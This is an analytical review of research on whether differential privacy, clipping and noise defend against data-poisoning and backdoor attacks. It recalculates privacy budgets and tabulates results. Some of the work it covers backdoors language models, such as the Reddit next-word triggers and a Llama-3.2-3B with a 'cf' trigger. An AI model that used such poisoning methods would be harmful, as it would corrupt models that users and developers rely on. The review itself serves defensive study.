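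Xie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in federated learning. Real attacks came close to the theoretical limit with few malicious clients but fell short of it with many. They also found that enlarging the malicious updates by a factor of 50 or 100 made little difference, which they attribute to clipping and noise.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that differential privacy itself is not the defence, and that robust learning algorithms explain much of its success against poisoning. This goes too far as a reading of the theorem, which limits the effect of a few poisoned units however the training achieves its ε. The argument is more convincing where attacks achieve less than the theoretical limit allows, because the guarantee doesn't explain that extra protection.

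## Why clipping does less against rare directions

Clipping probably accounts for some of the protection beyond the differential privacy guarantee, though it provides no guarantee by itself. A clipped gradient still pushes the model in the attacker's direction, and the noise is meant to hide that push. Because clipping and noise work differently, an attack's poor performance against clipping may be weak evidence of how much the noise hides.

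### What clipping achieves alone

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) varied the two steps separately in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They had noticed that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those of clean examples and point in different directions.

In one attack, a single poisoned record makes a model misclassify one chosen test record. On Purchase-100, which sorts shoppers into 100 types by what they buy, this worked 46.58% of the time against a simple linear classifier. Clipping to a length of 0.1, with no noise, cut the success rate to 9.33%. A looser bound of 4 with a little noise gave about the same result, 8.97%.

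Clipping was much less effective once the attacker could add several records. The attack then succeeded at least 94.67% of the time at every clipping bound, and the tightest bound only raised the average number of records needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipped gradients that point the same way still add up, so five of length 1 push the model as far as one of length 5. Adding enough noise cut the attack's success rate to 7.14%, but the classifier lost about three quarters of its accuracy.

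Hong and colleagues also tested attacks that try to lower accuracy on all inputs. When they flipped labels at random, with poison equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, and adding noise did not reduce it further. Clipping failed against a stronger attack whose 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of three pictures. Copying examples is the easiest way to make clipped gradients add up, because identical examples have identical gradients.

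According to the paper, the settings that helped without ruining the model gave no meaningful privacy guarantee. They are a form of weak differential privacy, and much of their benefit came from clipping.

### Large gradients and unusual ones

Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, shows why ordinary backdoors suffer from clipping. An example with features x and label y has the gradient

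g = ℓ′ · x,

where ℓ′ is a number that depends on how wrong the model's current answer is. As Jagielski and colleagues explain, standard attacks try to make ℓ′ large, because doubling it halves the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs. Under clipping this no longer works. Once a gradient has reached the maximum length, making the model more wrong gains the attacker nothing.

Attackers can instead choose a direction in which even a short push stands out. In a hypothetical two-dimensional plot, each dot marks the sum of the gradients in one training step. Over many steps on clean data, the dots form a long, flat ellipse, with a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A poisoned example shifts the whole ellipse.

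Suppose the clipping bound is 1 and the clean gradients are already within it. An ordinary backdoor whose gradient points right with a length of 20 would shift the ellipse by two standard deviations. Clipping reduces the shift to a tenth of a standard deviation, so the clean and poisoned ellipses overlap almost completely. A gradient that points up needs a length of only 1 to shift the ellipse by two standard deviations, so clipping does not change it.

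Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction makes the flat ellipse much rounder. The upward shift falls from 2 standard deviations to 0.2, while the rightward shift barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.09. DP-SGD's guarantee allows for the possibility that clean data doesn't vary at all in the attacker's direction, so it relies on the noise alone to hide the shift.

### The least-variance audit

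Jagielski and colleagues find such a direction from the training data. They use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find a poisoned input x_p whose dot product with the clean inputs, x_p · x, varies as little as possible. They scale x_p to about the length of a normal input, label it with the class the model considers least likely, and insert up to eight copies.

Their purpose was to audit DP-SGD, meaning to measure how much a real training procedure leaks. They trained 500 models on clean data and 500 on poisoned data, and chose the threshold on the models' response to x_p that best separated the two groups. Then they trained another 500 of each and counted how many passed the threshold. If a share p₁ of the poisoned models and p₀ of the clean ones pass, with k copies of the poison, group privacy implies (ignoring δ) that

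ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

With one copy, if 300 of the 500 poisoned models and 100 of the 500 clean ones pass the threshold, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. The actual calculation replaces both shares with cautious estimates so that the bound holds with 99% confidence. As a result, the bound from 500 trials can't exceed 4.54, even if the threshold separates the models perfectly.

For a small neural network trained on Purchase-100 with a proved ε of 4, the audit measured an ε of 0.46. A standard privacy attack, which guesses whether an ordinary record was in the training data, measured only 0.04. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the least-variance audit measured an ε 3.84 times as large on average as an ordinary backdoor with a white square in the corner did. On CIFAR-10, the white square gave no positive measurement.

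The audits also varied the clipping bound and the randomness of the network's starting weights. These are the measured values for a small network on Fashion-MNIST.

| Noise | Starting weights | Clipping at 0.5 | Clipping at 1 | Clipping at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| None | Random | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Enough for a proved ε of 4 | Fixed | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
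| Enough for a proved ε of 4 | Random | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

With fixed starting weights and no noise, the auditor could tell the models apart perfectly at every clipping bound. When the starting weights were random, tighter clipping made the models harder to tell apart, presumably because a smaller change to the weights is harder to distinguish from the differences between starting points. The proved ε does not include this benefit because it has to hold for any starting weights.

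No measurement exceeded the proved ε, so the guarantee held. But a defender who tested DP-SGD only with ordinary triggers would have overestimated its protection. Without noise, the proved ε is infinite, yet the ordinary backdoor on Fashion-MNIST gave a measured ε of at most 0.11. Anyone who took that figure for the true privacy loss would have wrongly concluded that clipping alone guarantees strong privacy.

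The audit detects a shift in the model's response to x_p that may be too small to change the label, so a measured ε is not an attack success rate. A low measured ε also doesn't prove that training is safe, because a better attack might yield a higher value.

### How close audits come now

Auditors call an inserted example a canary. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best audits now come within 30% of the proved ε in several settings. The gap depends heavily on what the auditor can insert and observe.

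*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the measurements closest to the proved limit. On CIFAR-10 with a proved ε of 8, its method measured about 6.7, or 84% of the limit, while two earlier methods of the same type measured 4.7 and 3.3. These methods insert many canaries into a single training run instead of training hundreds of models. The auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step and can insert gradients directly, without a picture that would produce them. Each canary's gradient has the maximum length C and changes only one parameter.

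The auditor adds up what happens to that parameter over T steps and divides by √T. If clean data contribute nothing in that direction, the score averages zero without the canary and

√T · q · C

with it, where q is the chance that the canary is in a given step's group. For the earlier example of 10,000 steps with groups of 1% and a noise level of 4, taking C as 1, the canary raises the average score by 1. The noise gives the score a standard deviation of 4, so the shift is only a quarter of a standard deviation. Without noise, the score would be exactly 0 if the canary was absent and close to 1 if it was present, and one look would settle the matter.

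A malicious client in federated learning could send an update of this kind, but an attacker who can only supply mislabelled pictures has much less control over the gradient.

Audits that insert real inputs and examine only the finished model usually measure less, although Modi and colleagues cite one that came nearly as close. Their own experiments, on small image networks with a proved ε of 10, gave these values.

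| Inserted example | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Least-variance input | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| Adversarially altered image | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 0.47 | 2.45 |

The least-variance input is still the strongest of the three. Its lead is large on CIFAR-10 but fairly small on MNIST, where an ordinary digit with the wrong label does almost as well.

These numbers are probably too high, because the audits behind them take two shortcuts common in recent work. The auditor picks the best threshold and measures the leak on the same models, which favors thresholds that did well by chance, and assumes the leak follows a Gaussian pattern. When Modi and colleagues dropped both shortcuts, the least-variance values fell to between 0 and 0.49. The 2020 audit used separate models to choose its threshold, so the rise from 0.46 to around 3 doesn't show that attacks have become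 six times stronger. However, the stricter method needs many models to detect a leak, and these audits trained only 400 each.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that canary images optimised for auditing revealed more leakage than random or mislabelled ones at the larger privacy budgets. The measured ε was still far below the proved ε in one set of results for a network trained from scratch, at about 0.39 compared with 8.

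Weak tests can be just as misleading for language models. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a model trained with clipping and a noise level of only about 0.004, far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The auditors wanted to identify at least 75% of the texts they had inserted, called canaries, while wrongly flagging no more than 25% of other texts. They met this target only with synthetic canaries sampled from a language model. Testing with only the older types of canary would have made it seem that this tiny amount of noise had nearly eliminated the privacy leakage.

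### Rare directions and rare inputs

A rare direction, in which clean data hardly vary, is different from a rare input, which people seldom encounter. The least-variance input is an artificial combination of pixels that probably doesn't resemble any photograph. A picture of a Southwest aircraft shares much more with the clean data, so clipping and ordinary training could weaken a backdoor based on such pictures more than the least-variance audit suggests.

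Some evidence links rarity to greater measured privacy leakage. Modi and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits so that 75% of even digits were red and the rest blue, with the proportions reversed for odd digits. A canary in its class's less common colour gave a measured ε of 1.145, compared with 0.043 for one in the common colour. However, the less common colour still made up a quarter of its class, so it was not very rare, and both values dropped to zero when the threshold was set using separate models.

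They also tested a filter that repeatedly drops the few examples in each class whose gradients have the largest single component. When the less common colour made up only 0.5% of a class, the filter removed all the digits in that colour but only about 1% of the others. When it made up 25%, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the digits in that colour.

Rare natural examples can have unusual gradients, and the rarer they are, the more they stand out. The filter detects large components, however, and clipping limits their size. Testing whether an edge-case backdoor benefits from a rare direction would require comparing the clipped gradients of mislabelled Southwest aircraft with those of ordinary aircraft, and measuring how much of the difference lies in directions where clean gradients barely vary.

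## Where the claim of resistance to differential privacy comes from

Avent and colleagues write in their survey that edge-case backdoors are "able to bypass differential privacy defenses". The only source they cite for this is the paper that introduced these backdoors. In it, Wang and colleagues tested weak differential privacy and found that enough noise did stop the backdoor.

The claim grew out of an argument that can be followed in the titles of three papers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues published *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* in 2018. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues answered in 2019 with *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* Wang and colleagues ended the title of their edge-case paper with "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning", and they write on the paper's web page that they "finally conclude the saga".

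### Clipping and noise against model replacement

The 2018 attack works by model replacement. A malicious client trains a backdoored model and multiplies its update so that the backdoor survives averaging with the other clients' updates. If 1,000 clients have equal weight and the honest updates are small, multiplying by 1,000 replaces the shared model with the backdoored one in a single round. Clipping is an obvious countermeasure because it limits the size of each client's update.

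Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested client-level clipping and noise on a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts. Their backdoors made the model finish a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker knew the clipping bound, since the server sends it to every client. A thousand clients took part in a single round, and the team measured success straight after it.

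The attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the 1,000 clients, though it worked much better for some sentences than others. With noise of 0.1, the model still gave the attacker's word 25% of the time, a fairly high rate for a task where even a good model predicts the next word correctly only about 20% of the time. The noise test left out five of the ten sentences because their updates exceeded its clipping bound of 15, so the 25% applies only to backdoors that fit within the bound.

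Tighter clipping and more noise did make the attack ineffective, but they also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that client-level differential privacy can weaken the backdoor only by also reducing accuracy on the main task, and they didn't claim that the attack defeats differential privacy.

Another of their measurements anticipates the edge-case idea. They compared the lengths of the updates needed for different trigger sentences, each scaled up by a factor of 80. When the trigger ended in "is", which occurs 8.6 million times in the Reddit data, the update's length was 53.3. Replacing "is" with "tastes", which occurs 11,000 times, reduced the length to 26.7. A clipping bound of 30 would shorten the first update and leave the second unchanged. A rarer trigger can therefore lose less to clipping, although the bound of 15 would shorten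 both updates.

### Weak DP on handwritten digits

Sun and colleagues thought earlier tests had made the attack too easy. They used handwritten digits from EMNIST and treated each of 3,383 writers as one client with about 100 images. Thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in the earlier work, honest clients could also hold correctly labelled examples of those sevens.

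Without a defence, the backdoor's success depended heavily on the share of clients the attacker controlled. The team compared one attacker in every round (equivalent to 3.3% of all clients) with one in every tenth round (0.33%). Both runs targeted about 300 images of sevens by 30 writers. The backdoor became less effective as the attacker's share fell below 1%. It was also harder to plant when it had to cover more writers, whose sevens differ.

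The defence tests assumed a strong attacker who controlled one client in every round and knew the clipping bound. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2, so a bound of 3 left most of them unchanged. It also stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 was too loose to stop the attack alone. When the server also added Gaussian noise of 0.025 to each parameter, this weakened the backdoor further and barely reduced overall accuracy.

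Sun and colleagues called this combination weak differential privacy. They explained that reasonable privacy normally takes a relatively large amount of noise, but that they could use less because "our goal is not privacy". They looked for enough noise to limit the attacks in practice. They did not report ε or give a general method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise.

Weak DP was therefore a defence against backdoors from the start. Neither its success on EMNIST nor a failure elsewhere would be much evidence of how well a real privacy guarantee would work.

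### What the edge-case paper tested

For their digit experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the 3,383 clients, the 30 participants per round and the aim of turning sevens into ones. The main change was that they used sevens from Swedish church records, which by default no honest client had. If weak DP had worked on EMNIST partly because honest clients kept correcting the attacker's labels, it would not have that help here.

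The paper's introduction describes edge-case attacks as robust to defences "based on differential privacy", as well as to clipping, Krum and Multi-Krum. The paper's later list of defences specifies the privacy defence as weak DP, in which the server adds Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation to the combined model.

The main paper covers weak DP in much less detail than the other defences. Its plots of attack success over time cover Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and clipping, for both aircraft and tweets. Weak DP appears in a single plot for the Southwest backdoor, in a discussion of fairness, with noise ranging from 0.0005 to 0.003. No plot tests the noise from Sun and colleagues' 2019 paper on the Swedish sevens, which would have been the obvious follow-up to that paper.

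The finding reported with the plot is nearly the opposite of the introduction's claim. Wang and colleagues observe that adding noise "can defend" against the backdoor. They object that noise also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole and on ordinary aircraft, and lowered it even more on correctly labelled Southwest aircraft.

Two details make the result harder to interpret. The paper describes the setting as the same one used in its fairness test of Krum, where ten honest clients also held Southwest pictures. If so, those clients probably helped remove the backdoor, and the attack might withstand more noise if the attacker held all the pictures. The appendix also lists noise values of 0.005, 0.001 and 0.002, all apparently for the Southwest task, and these don't match the range in the plot. One of the Southwest labels may be a mistake for another task.

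In a published review of Wang and colleagues' paper, a NeurIPS reviewer was surprised that the defence based on differential privacy did so badly, since limiting each user's influence should weaken the attack. The reviewer asked whether clipping gave the same user-level guarantee as an established method for training language models privately. Because accuracy on ordinary inputs had stayed fairly steady, the reviewer also wondered whether Wang and colleagues had calibrated the defence correctly.

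The authors replied that they had tuned the defences to preserve ordinary accuracy. In the digit experiment, for example, they aimed for about 90% within 500 rounds. They had tried a wide range of noise levels for weak DP and found that high noise was effective against the attack but hurt the main task too much. They didn't give an ε.

This reply makes clear that the test began with a limit on lost accuracy and then checked whether the backdoor survived the defences that stayed within it. This is a reasonable test for someone who has to deploy a model, but it doesn't show what happens under a given privacy guarantee.

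### How much noise that was

Whether 0.003 is a lot of noise depends on how far one client can move the model. Suppose the server averages the updates of n equally weighted clients, each clipped to a length of C. A single client can then shift the average by at most C/n. If the noise on each parameter of the average has standard deviation s, the noise level in the sense used for DP-SGD, often called the noise multiplier, is

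noise level = s / (C/n) = s · n / C.

Wang and colleagues had ten clients per round and list a clipping bound of 2 for the Southwest task. Their largest plotted noise therefore gives

0.003 × 10 / 2 = 0.015.

Both the bound and the equal weights are assumptions about this run. The authors confirmed in their reply that they had built weak DP on top of clipping, but they list the bound of 2 under the clipping defence. The server also weighted clients by how much data they held. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values, because the bound would have to be 0.03, about one seventieth of the listed value, for noise of 0.003 to reach a level of 1.

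A noise level can be turned into an ε. *Great but Manageable Expectations* (2019), a post on the mathematics of differential privacy, uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. At a noise level of z, the divergence of order λ between the results with and without one client is at most λ/(2z²). A standard conversion then gives, for the best choice of λ,

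ε = 1/(2z²) + √(2 ln(1/δ)) / z.

At z = 0.015 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is about 2,222 and the second about 320, so ε is about 2,500 for a single round. The table applies the same calculation to all three papers, assuming that clients had equal weight and that the server added the noise to the average.

| Test | Clients per round | Clipping bound | Standard deviation of noise | Noise level | ε for one round |
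|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 1,000 | 15 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, if 0.025 is the variance | 30 | 5 | 0.158 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| Sun and colleagues, if 0.025 is the standard deviation | 30 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 54 |
| Wang and colleagues, largest plotted noise | 10 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 2,500 |
| Wang and colleagues, smallest plotted noise | 10 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 82,000 |

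Sun and colleagues have two rows because their text calls 0.025 a variance, while the caption of the matching plot uses the symbol for a standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, their "weak" noise was almost as strong as the noise in some genuinely private training, but if it is the standard deviation, the noise was about six times weaker than that.

The ε values cover one client's participation in one round. Further rounds add to them. Choosing clients at random reduces them, but for Wang and colleagues, who used ten of 200 clients per round, the reduction would be only about ln 20, or 3, from 2,500. Because an ε of that size is finite, the training is formally differentially private, but one client can still change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^2,500, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any outcome in practice.

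In the first row, the backdoor partly survived even though the privacy looks strong, probably because there were so many attackers. Fifty malicious clients pushing in the same direction could shift the average by up to 50 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.75, which is 7.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. An ε of 0.7 for one client offers no useful protection against 50, so the result is consistent with the guarantee.

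Relative to one client's influence, the largest noise that Wang and colleagues plotted was at most a tenth of what Sun and colleagues had used in 2019. Wang and colleagues therefore didn't show that their edge-case backdoor survives the noise level that had worked in the earlier experiment. However, the two experiments used different networks and data, so that noise level might well have ruined the aircraft model.

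### Why so little noise already costs accuracy

It may seem odd that noise this small could hurt a model at all. The explanation lies in the number of parameters. The CIFAR-10 network has about 9.2 million, and each one gets its own random draw. The total length of the noise is the standard deviation times the square root of that number, or

0.003 × √9,200,000 ≈ 9.1.

The average of ten updates, each clipped to a length of 2, can't be longer than 2. So at the top of the plotted range, the noise added in each round was more than four times as long as the average update.

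Only the noise along the direction of a client's update helps hide that client. In any single direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, while one client can shift the average by 0.2, or 67 times as much. Noise that is far too weak to hide a client can therefore still disturb the whole network. Where the noise stopped the backdoor, it probably did so by disrupting the weights in general, which would also explain the damage to ordinary accuracy.

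A meaningful privacy guarantee in this simulation would have required so much noise that no model could learn much. By a rough approximation, bringing ε below 10 over 500 rounds, with ten of 200 clients chosen at random, takes a noise level of about 1. The noise added in every round would then have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a total length of about 600, while the average update has a length of at most 2.

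The number of clients changes the picture completely. With 1,000 clients per round and the same bound of 2, a noise level of 1 needs a standard deviation of only

1 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.002,

which lies inside the range that Wang and colleagues plotted. A large phone network could add about the same noise to each parameter as they did and get a real guarantee in return. One malicious phone would also have a hundredth of the influence that a client had in their simulation. The aircraft test is therefore more informative about ten hospitals than about a million phones. For a small group of hospitals, it does suggest that noise added by the server to protect a whole client costs too much accuracy.

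In these simulations, noise small enough to preserve accuracy did not stop edge-case backdoors, but more noise did stop the Southwest backdoor. Testing whether such backdoors can survive training with a useful ε would require experiments with a computed privacy budget.

### How surveys repeated the claim

The survey by Avent and colleagues first appeared in December 2019, seven months before the edge-case paper, so the sentence about bypassing differential privacy must come from a later revision. The survey has many authors, including all four who wrote the 2019 paper on weak DP. Those four were reporting a result against their own defence, which may be why they accepted it so readily.

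The same paragraph shows how the word "weak" was dropped. It describes a server that clips updates, combines them and adds Gaussian noise, and calls this procedure "identical to training with differential privacy". The steps are identical, but the guarantee depends on the amount of noise, which can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Treating the two procedures as the same makes a failure of weak DP look like a failure of differential privacy.

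Avent and colleagues called the earlier success of weak DP preliminary and wrote that more work was needed to verify whether differential privacy can be an effective defence. They also considered it unclear how to choose the clipping bound and the noise for a given model and share of malicious devices. Quoting only the sentence about bypassing omits this uncertainty.

*A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) makes a broader version of the claim, also added after the survey first appeared. It describes edge-case backdoors as "resistant to the current defending methods", without naming differential privacy or any exception. Even the original experiments don't support a claim this broad, because Krum blocked the plain data-poisoning attack on both aircraft and tweets.

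More recent work doesn't always repeat the strong version of the claim. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as suggesting that differential privacy makes federated learning more robust to backdoors, then challenges that view on other grounds. It describes weak DP as a lightweight empirical defence and lists it separately from studies of formal privacy and from certified robustness. Its overview lists edge-case backdoors as one of several ways to poison data and doesn't mention any special resistance to privacy noise.

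The word "weak" can be confusing because it is used in two ways. Ponomareva and colleagues see advantages in training with even a weak but finite formal guarantee, meaning a large ε that someone has calculated and stated. In the backdoor literature, "weak DP" usually comes without a stated ε. Ponomareva and colleagues also urge researchers to report privacy guarantees fully and consistently. If the plot of the Southwest backdoor had shown an ε in the thousands next to each noise value, few readers would have taken it for a test of differential privacy.

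## Experiments under computed privacy budgets

At least four studies have measured how often a backdoor succeeds when training has a calculated ε, but only one used a backdoor from the edge-case literature. The others show how differential privacy affects backdoors in general, and applying their results to rare natural inputs takes some judgement.

### The triggers and the protected units

Most of these studies used added triggers, which are not edge cases. Naseri and colleagues turned one corner pixel of handwritten digits white and labelled the images "0". They also inserted "I feel great" into tweets that they labelled negative. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) put a 4 × 4 pixel patch in the corner of photographs. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) inserted the string "cf" into film reviews.

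Naseri and colleagues also tried two natural triggers. One backdoor made a CIFAR-10 classifier label red cars as cats. The other made a model finish sentences about London with a word the attacker chose, as in "living in London is cheap". They don't measure how rare either trigger is. Red is a common colour for a car, but the attacker received the red cars when the data were divided, so honest clients probably had few of them. The London sentences closely resemble the Athens sentences that Wang and colleagues count as edge cases.

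Li and colleagues used a white square on images. For tweets, they used the edge-case backdoor from Wang and colleagues, which targets positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos.

In the table, a client-level ε comes from noise that the server adds. A record-level ε in the two federated studies comes from clients that run DP-SGD on their own data. Razmi et al. and Waheed et al. trained models centrally, without clients.

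| Study | Data and trigger | Edge case? | Protected unit | ε | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseri and colleagues | EMNIST, white pixel | No | Client | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Naseri and colleagues | EMNIST, white pixel | No | Client | 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Naseri and colleagues | EMNIST, white pixel | No | Record | 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Naseri and colleagues | EMNIST, white pixel | No | Record | 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
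| Naseri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, red cars | Natural, rarity not measured | Client | 2.8 | 8% | 78% |
| Naseri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, red cars | Natural, rarity not measured | Client | 6 | 48% | 82% |
| Naseri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, red cars | Natural, rarity not measured | Record | 2.5 | 10% | 67% |
| Naseri and colleagues | CIFAR-10, red cars | Natural, rarity not measured | Record | 7 | 43% | 79% |
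| Naseri and colleagues | Reddit, London sentences | Natural, rarity not measured | Client | 1.2 | 39% to 50% | 16% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Reddit, London sentences | Natural, rarity not measured | Record | 1.7 | 43% to 55% | 15% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Tweets, "I feel great" | No | Client | 2.2 | 15% | 55% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Tweets, "I feel great" | No | Record | 1.9 | 20% | 58% |
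| Razmi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, patch, DP-SGD | No | Record | 2 | At most 1% | 88.7% |
| Razmi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, patch, ALIBI | No | Label of one record | 2 | At most 1% | 89.5% |
| Razmi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, patch, LP-2ST | No | Label of one record | 0.9 | At most 1% | 79.9% |
| Razmi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, patch, PATE without noise | No | None | No guarantee | At most 1% | 85.0% |
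| Waheed and colleagues | Film reviews, "cf" in 67 records | No | Record | 1 | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Waheed and colleagues | Film reviews, "cf" in 673 records | No | Record | 1 | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| Waheed and colleagues | Film reviews, "cf" in 3,367 records | No | Record | 1 | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST, white square, attackers add noise | No | Record | 1 | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST, white square, attackers skip noise | No | Honest clients' records | 1 | 99.7% | 83.4% |
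| Li and colleagues | Tweets about Lanthimos, attackers add noise | Yes | Record | 1 | 98.9% | 57.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Tweets about Lanthimos, attackers skip noise | Yes | Honest clients' records | 1 | 99.7% | 60.6% |

### Noise added by the server

In the EMNIST test, Naseri and colleagues had 2,400 clients with 100 images each. Each of the 300 rounds used 24 clients, one of them an attacker. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 88% of the time and clean accuracy was 92%. Central DP at ε = 3 cut attack success to 6% and clean accuracy to 78%. Loosening the budget to ε = 8 recovered only five points of accuracy, and attack success rose to 38%.

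The results for the red cars were similar, with attack success falling from 90% without a defence to 48% at ε = 6 and 8% at ε = 2.8. The natural trigger was therefore not clearly harder to suppress than the white pixel, though the two tests used different data, networks and numbers of clients.

Naseri and colleagues' results don't always support their conclusion that differential privacy defends better than clipping alone or weak DP. On EMNIST, clipping updates to a length of 3 cut attack success to 7% and left clean accuracy at about 90%. Central DP at ε = 3 gave almost the same protection, but accuracy was 12 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with clipping alone, 14% with weak DP, and 48% with central DP at ε = 6. A model with a formal privacy guarantee can therefore be easier to backdoor than one without, though the difference here may be due to the runs'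 different clipping bounds.

The case for differential privacy (DP) is stronger if the defender also wants privacy. Naseri and colleagues found that clipping and weak DP did little to stop an attacker from working out whose records were in the training data, while both central and local DP made this much harder.

The backdoor on the London sentences succeeded 78% to 83% of the time without a defence and 39% to 50% of the time at ε = 1.2. That budget probably did not cover the attacker, so the result does not appear to break the privacy guarantee. If the budget had covered the attacker, the attacker could have raised the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^1.2, or about 3.3, ignoring δ. A model trained without the attacker would then have to finish these sentences with the attacker's words at least 12% of the time, which seems unlikely for a sentence such as "people in London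 are aggressive".

A better explanation is that the ε doesn't apply to this attacker. The privacy calculation assumes that the server picked its roughly ten clients per round at random from 51,548, so an honest client would take part 0.06 times on average in 300 rounds. The experiment put an attacker in every round, which means either one client with thousands of times the expected exposure or 300 different attackers. In both cases, an ε of 1.2 for one randomly chosen client can't limit the attack to a factor of 3.3 (e^1.2).

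In another set of EMNIST runs, all 100 clients took part in every round, and ten were attackers. Central DP at ε = 3 reduced attack success from 67% to 20%, with clean accuracy at 82%. By group privacy, ten attackers at this budget could multiply a small probability by up to e³⁰, so the guarantee doesn't explain the protection.

### The number of poisoned records

Waheed and colleagues show most clearly how protection weakens as the attacker poisons more records. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to rate film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker poisoned between six and 3,367 of the 67,349 training records. They repeated each run five times.

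Without privacy, six poisoned records gave the backdoor a success rate of only 17%, but 67 gave it 98.9%. With 67 records, DP-SGD at ε = 1 cut the success rate to 2.0%. With 673, it only halved the rate, to 50.2%, and with 3,367 it made almost no difference. To reach a success rate near 99% under DP-SGD, the attacker therefore needed at least ten times as many records as without privacy.

Waheed and colleagues attribute this pattern to group privacy. The direction of the effect is consistent with that explanation, but the numbers are far outside what the group privacy guarantee covers. At ε = 1, the guarantee stops being useful after a handful of records, far fewer than 67.

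The choice of ε hardly affected attack success, although the guarantee also implies that it should matter a great deal. At ε = 8, attack success was 3.6% with 67 poisoned records, 54.7% with 673 and 97.3% with 3,367, within a few percentage points of the results at ε = 1. Clipping probably provided much of the protection, since DP-SGD clips gradients at either budget. Waheed and colleagues describe 67 poisoned records as a few outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, and 3,367 as a subpopulation whose gradients share a direction.

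The Southwest aircraft set, with 784 pictures, is closest in size to the set of 673 film reviews. However, the reviews all contained the same two letters, while the aircraft pictures varied in angle and background. The gradients from the aircraft pictures may be less similar to each other, which would make them easier to suppress, but nobody has tested this on the aircraft set at a comparable ε.

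The unpoisoned model was 95.8% accurate without privacy, and private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. One reason for the modest loss is probably that the model had already learned English from other data and private training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the noise disturbed fewer weights.

Another defence, ONION, worked much better against large amounts of poison. It deletes words that a language model rates as out of place, and it kept attack success between about 7% and 8% at every poison count by removing the inserted "cf". An edge-case input contains nothing inserted by the attacker, so ONION would have to delete part of an ordinary sentence to have the same effect.

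Razmi and colleagues also found that the amount of poison was decisive. They fine-tuned an image network pretrained on ImageNet. In their main attack, they poisoned half of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class, about 2,500 images. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded 98.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.2%.

With only a tenth of the class poisoned, or about 500 pictures, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1% and clean accuracy at 88.7%. Those pictures made up 1% of the training set, the same share as the 673 film reviews with which the language-model backdoor still succeeded half the time. Evidently, a share of poisoned data that is harmless for one model and trigger can be dangerous for another.

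### Privacy for labels only

Two of the methods that Razmi and colleagues tested protect only the labels in the training data. ALIBI adds random noise to each label, then uses statistical inference during training to estimate the true label. LP-2ST randomly replaces some labels and trains in two stages. It uses the model from the first stage to limit the replacements to plausible classes.

Label differential privacy suits backdoor defense because it weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. It also needs less noise because it does not protect the images. With a tenth of the class poisoned, ALIBI, which uses this approach, reached 89.5% clean accuracy at ε = 2, slightly more than DP-SGD, and trained in less than half the time.

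The label-only guarantee limits how much changing a picture's label, but not the picture itself, can affect the trained model. This matches an edge-case attack that supplies real aircraft photographs labelled "truck", since the guarantee compares the resulting model with one trained on the same photographs labelled "airplane". The guarantee weakens with each mislabelled picture, and a given ε provides weaker privacy when it covers only a label than when it covers a whole record.

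With half the class poisoned, the attack still succeeded 39% of the time against LP-2ST at ε = 1, where clean accuracy was 78%. Label privacy therefore has much the same problem as DP-SGD when the poison count is large.

### Training settings that ε leaves out

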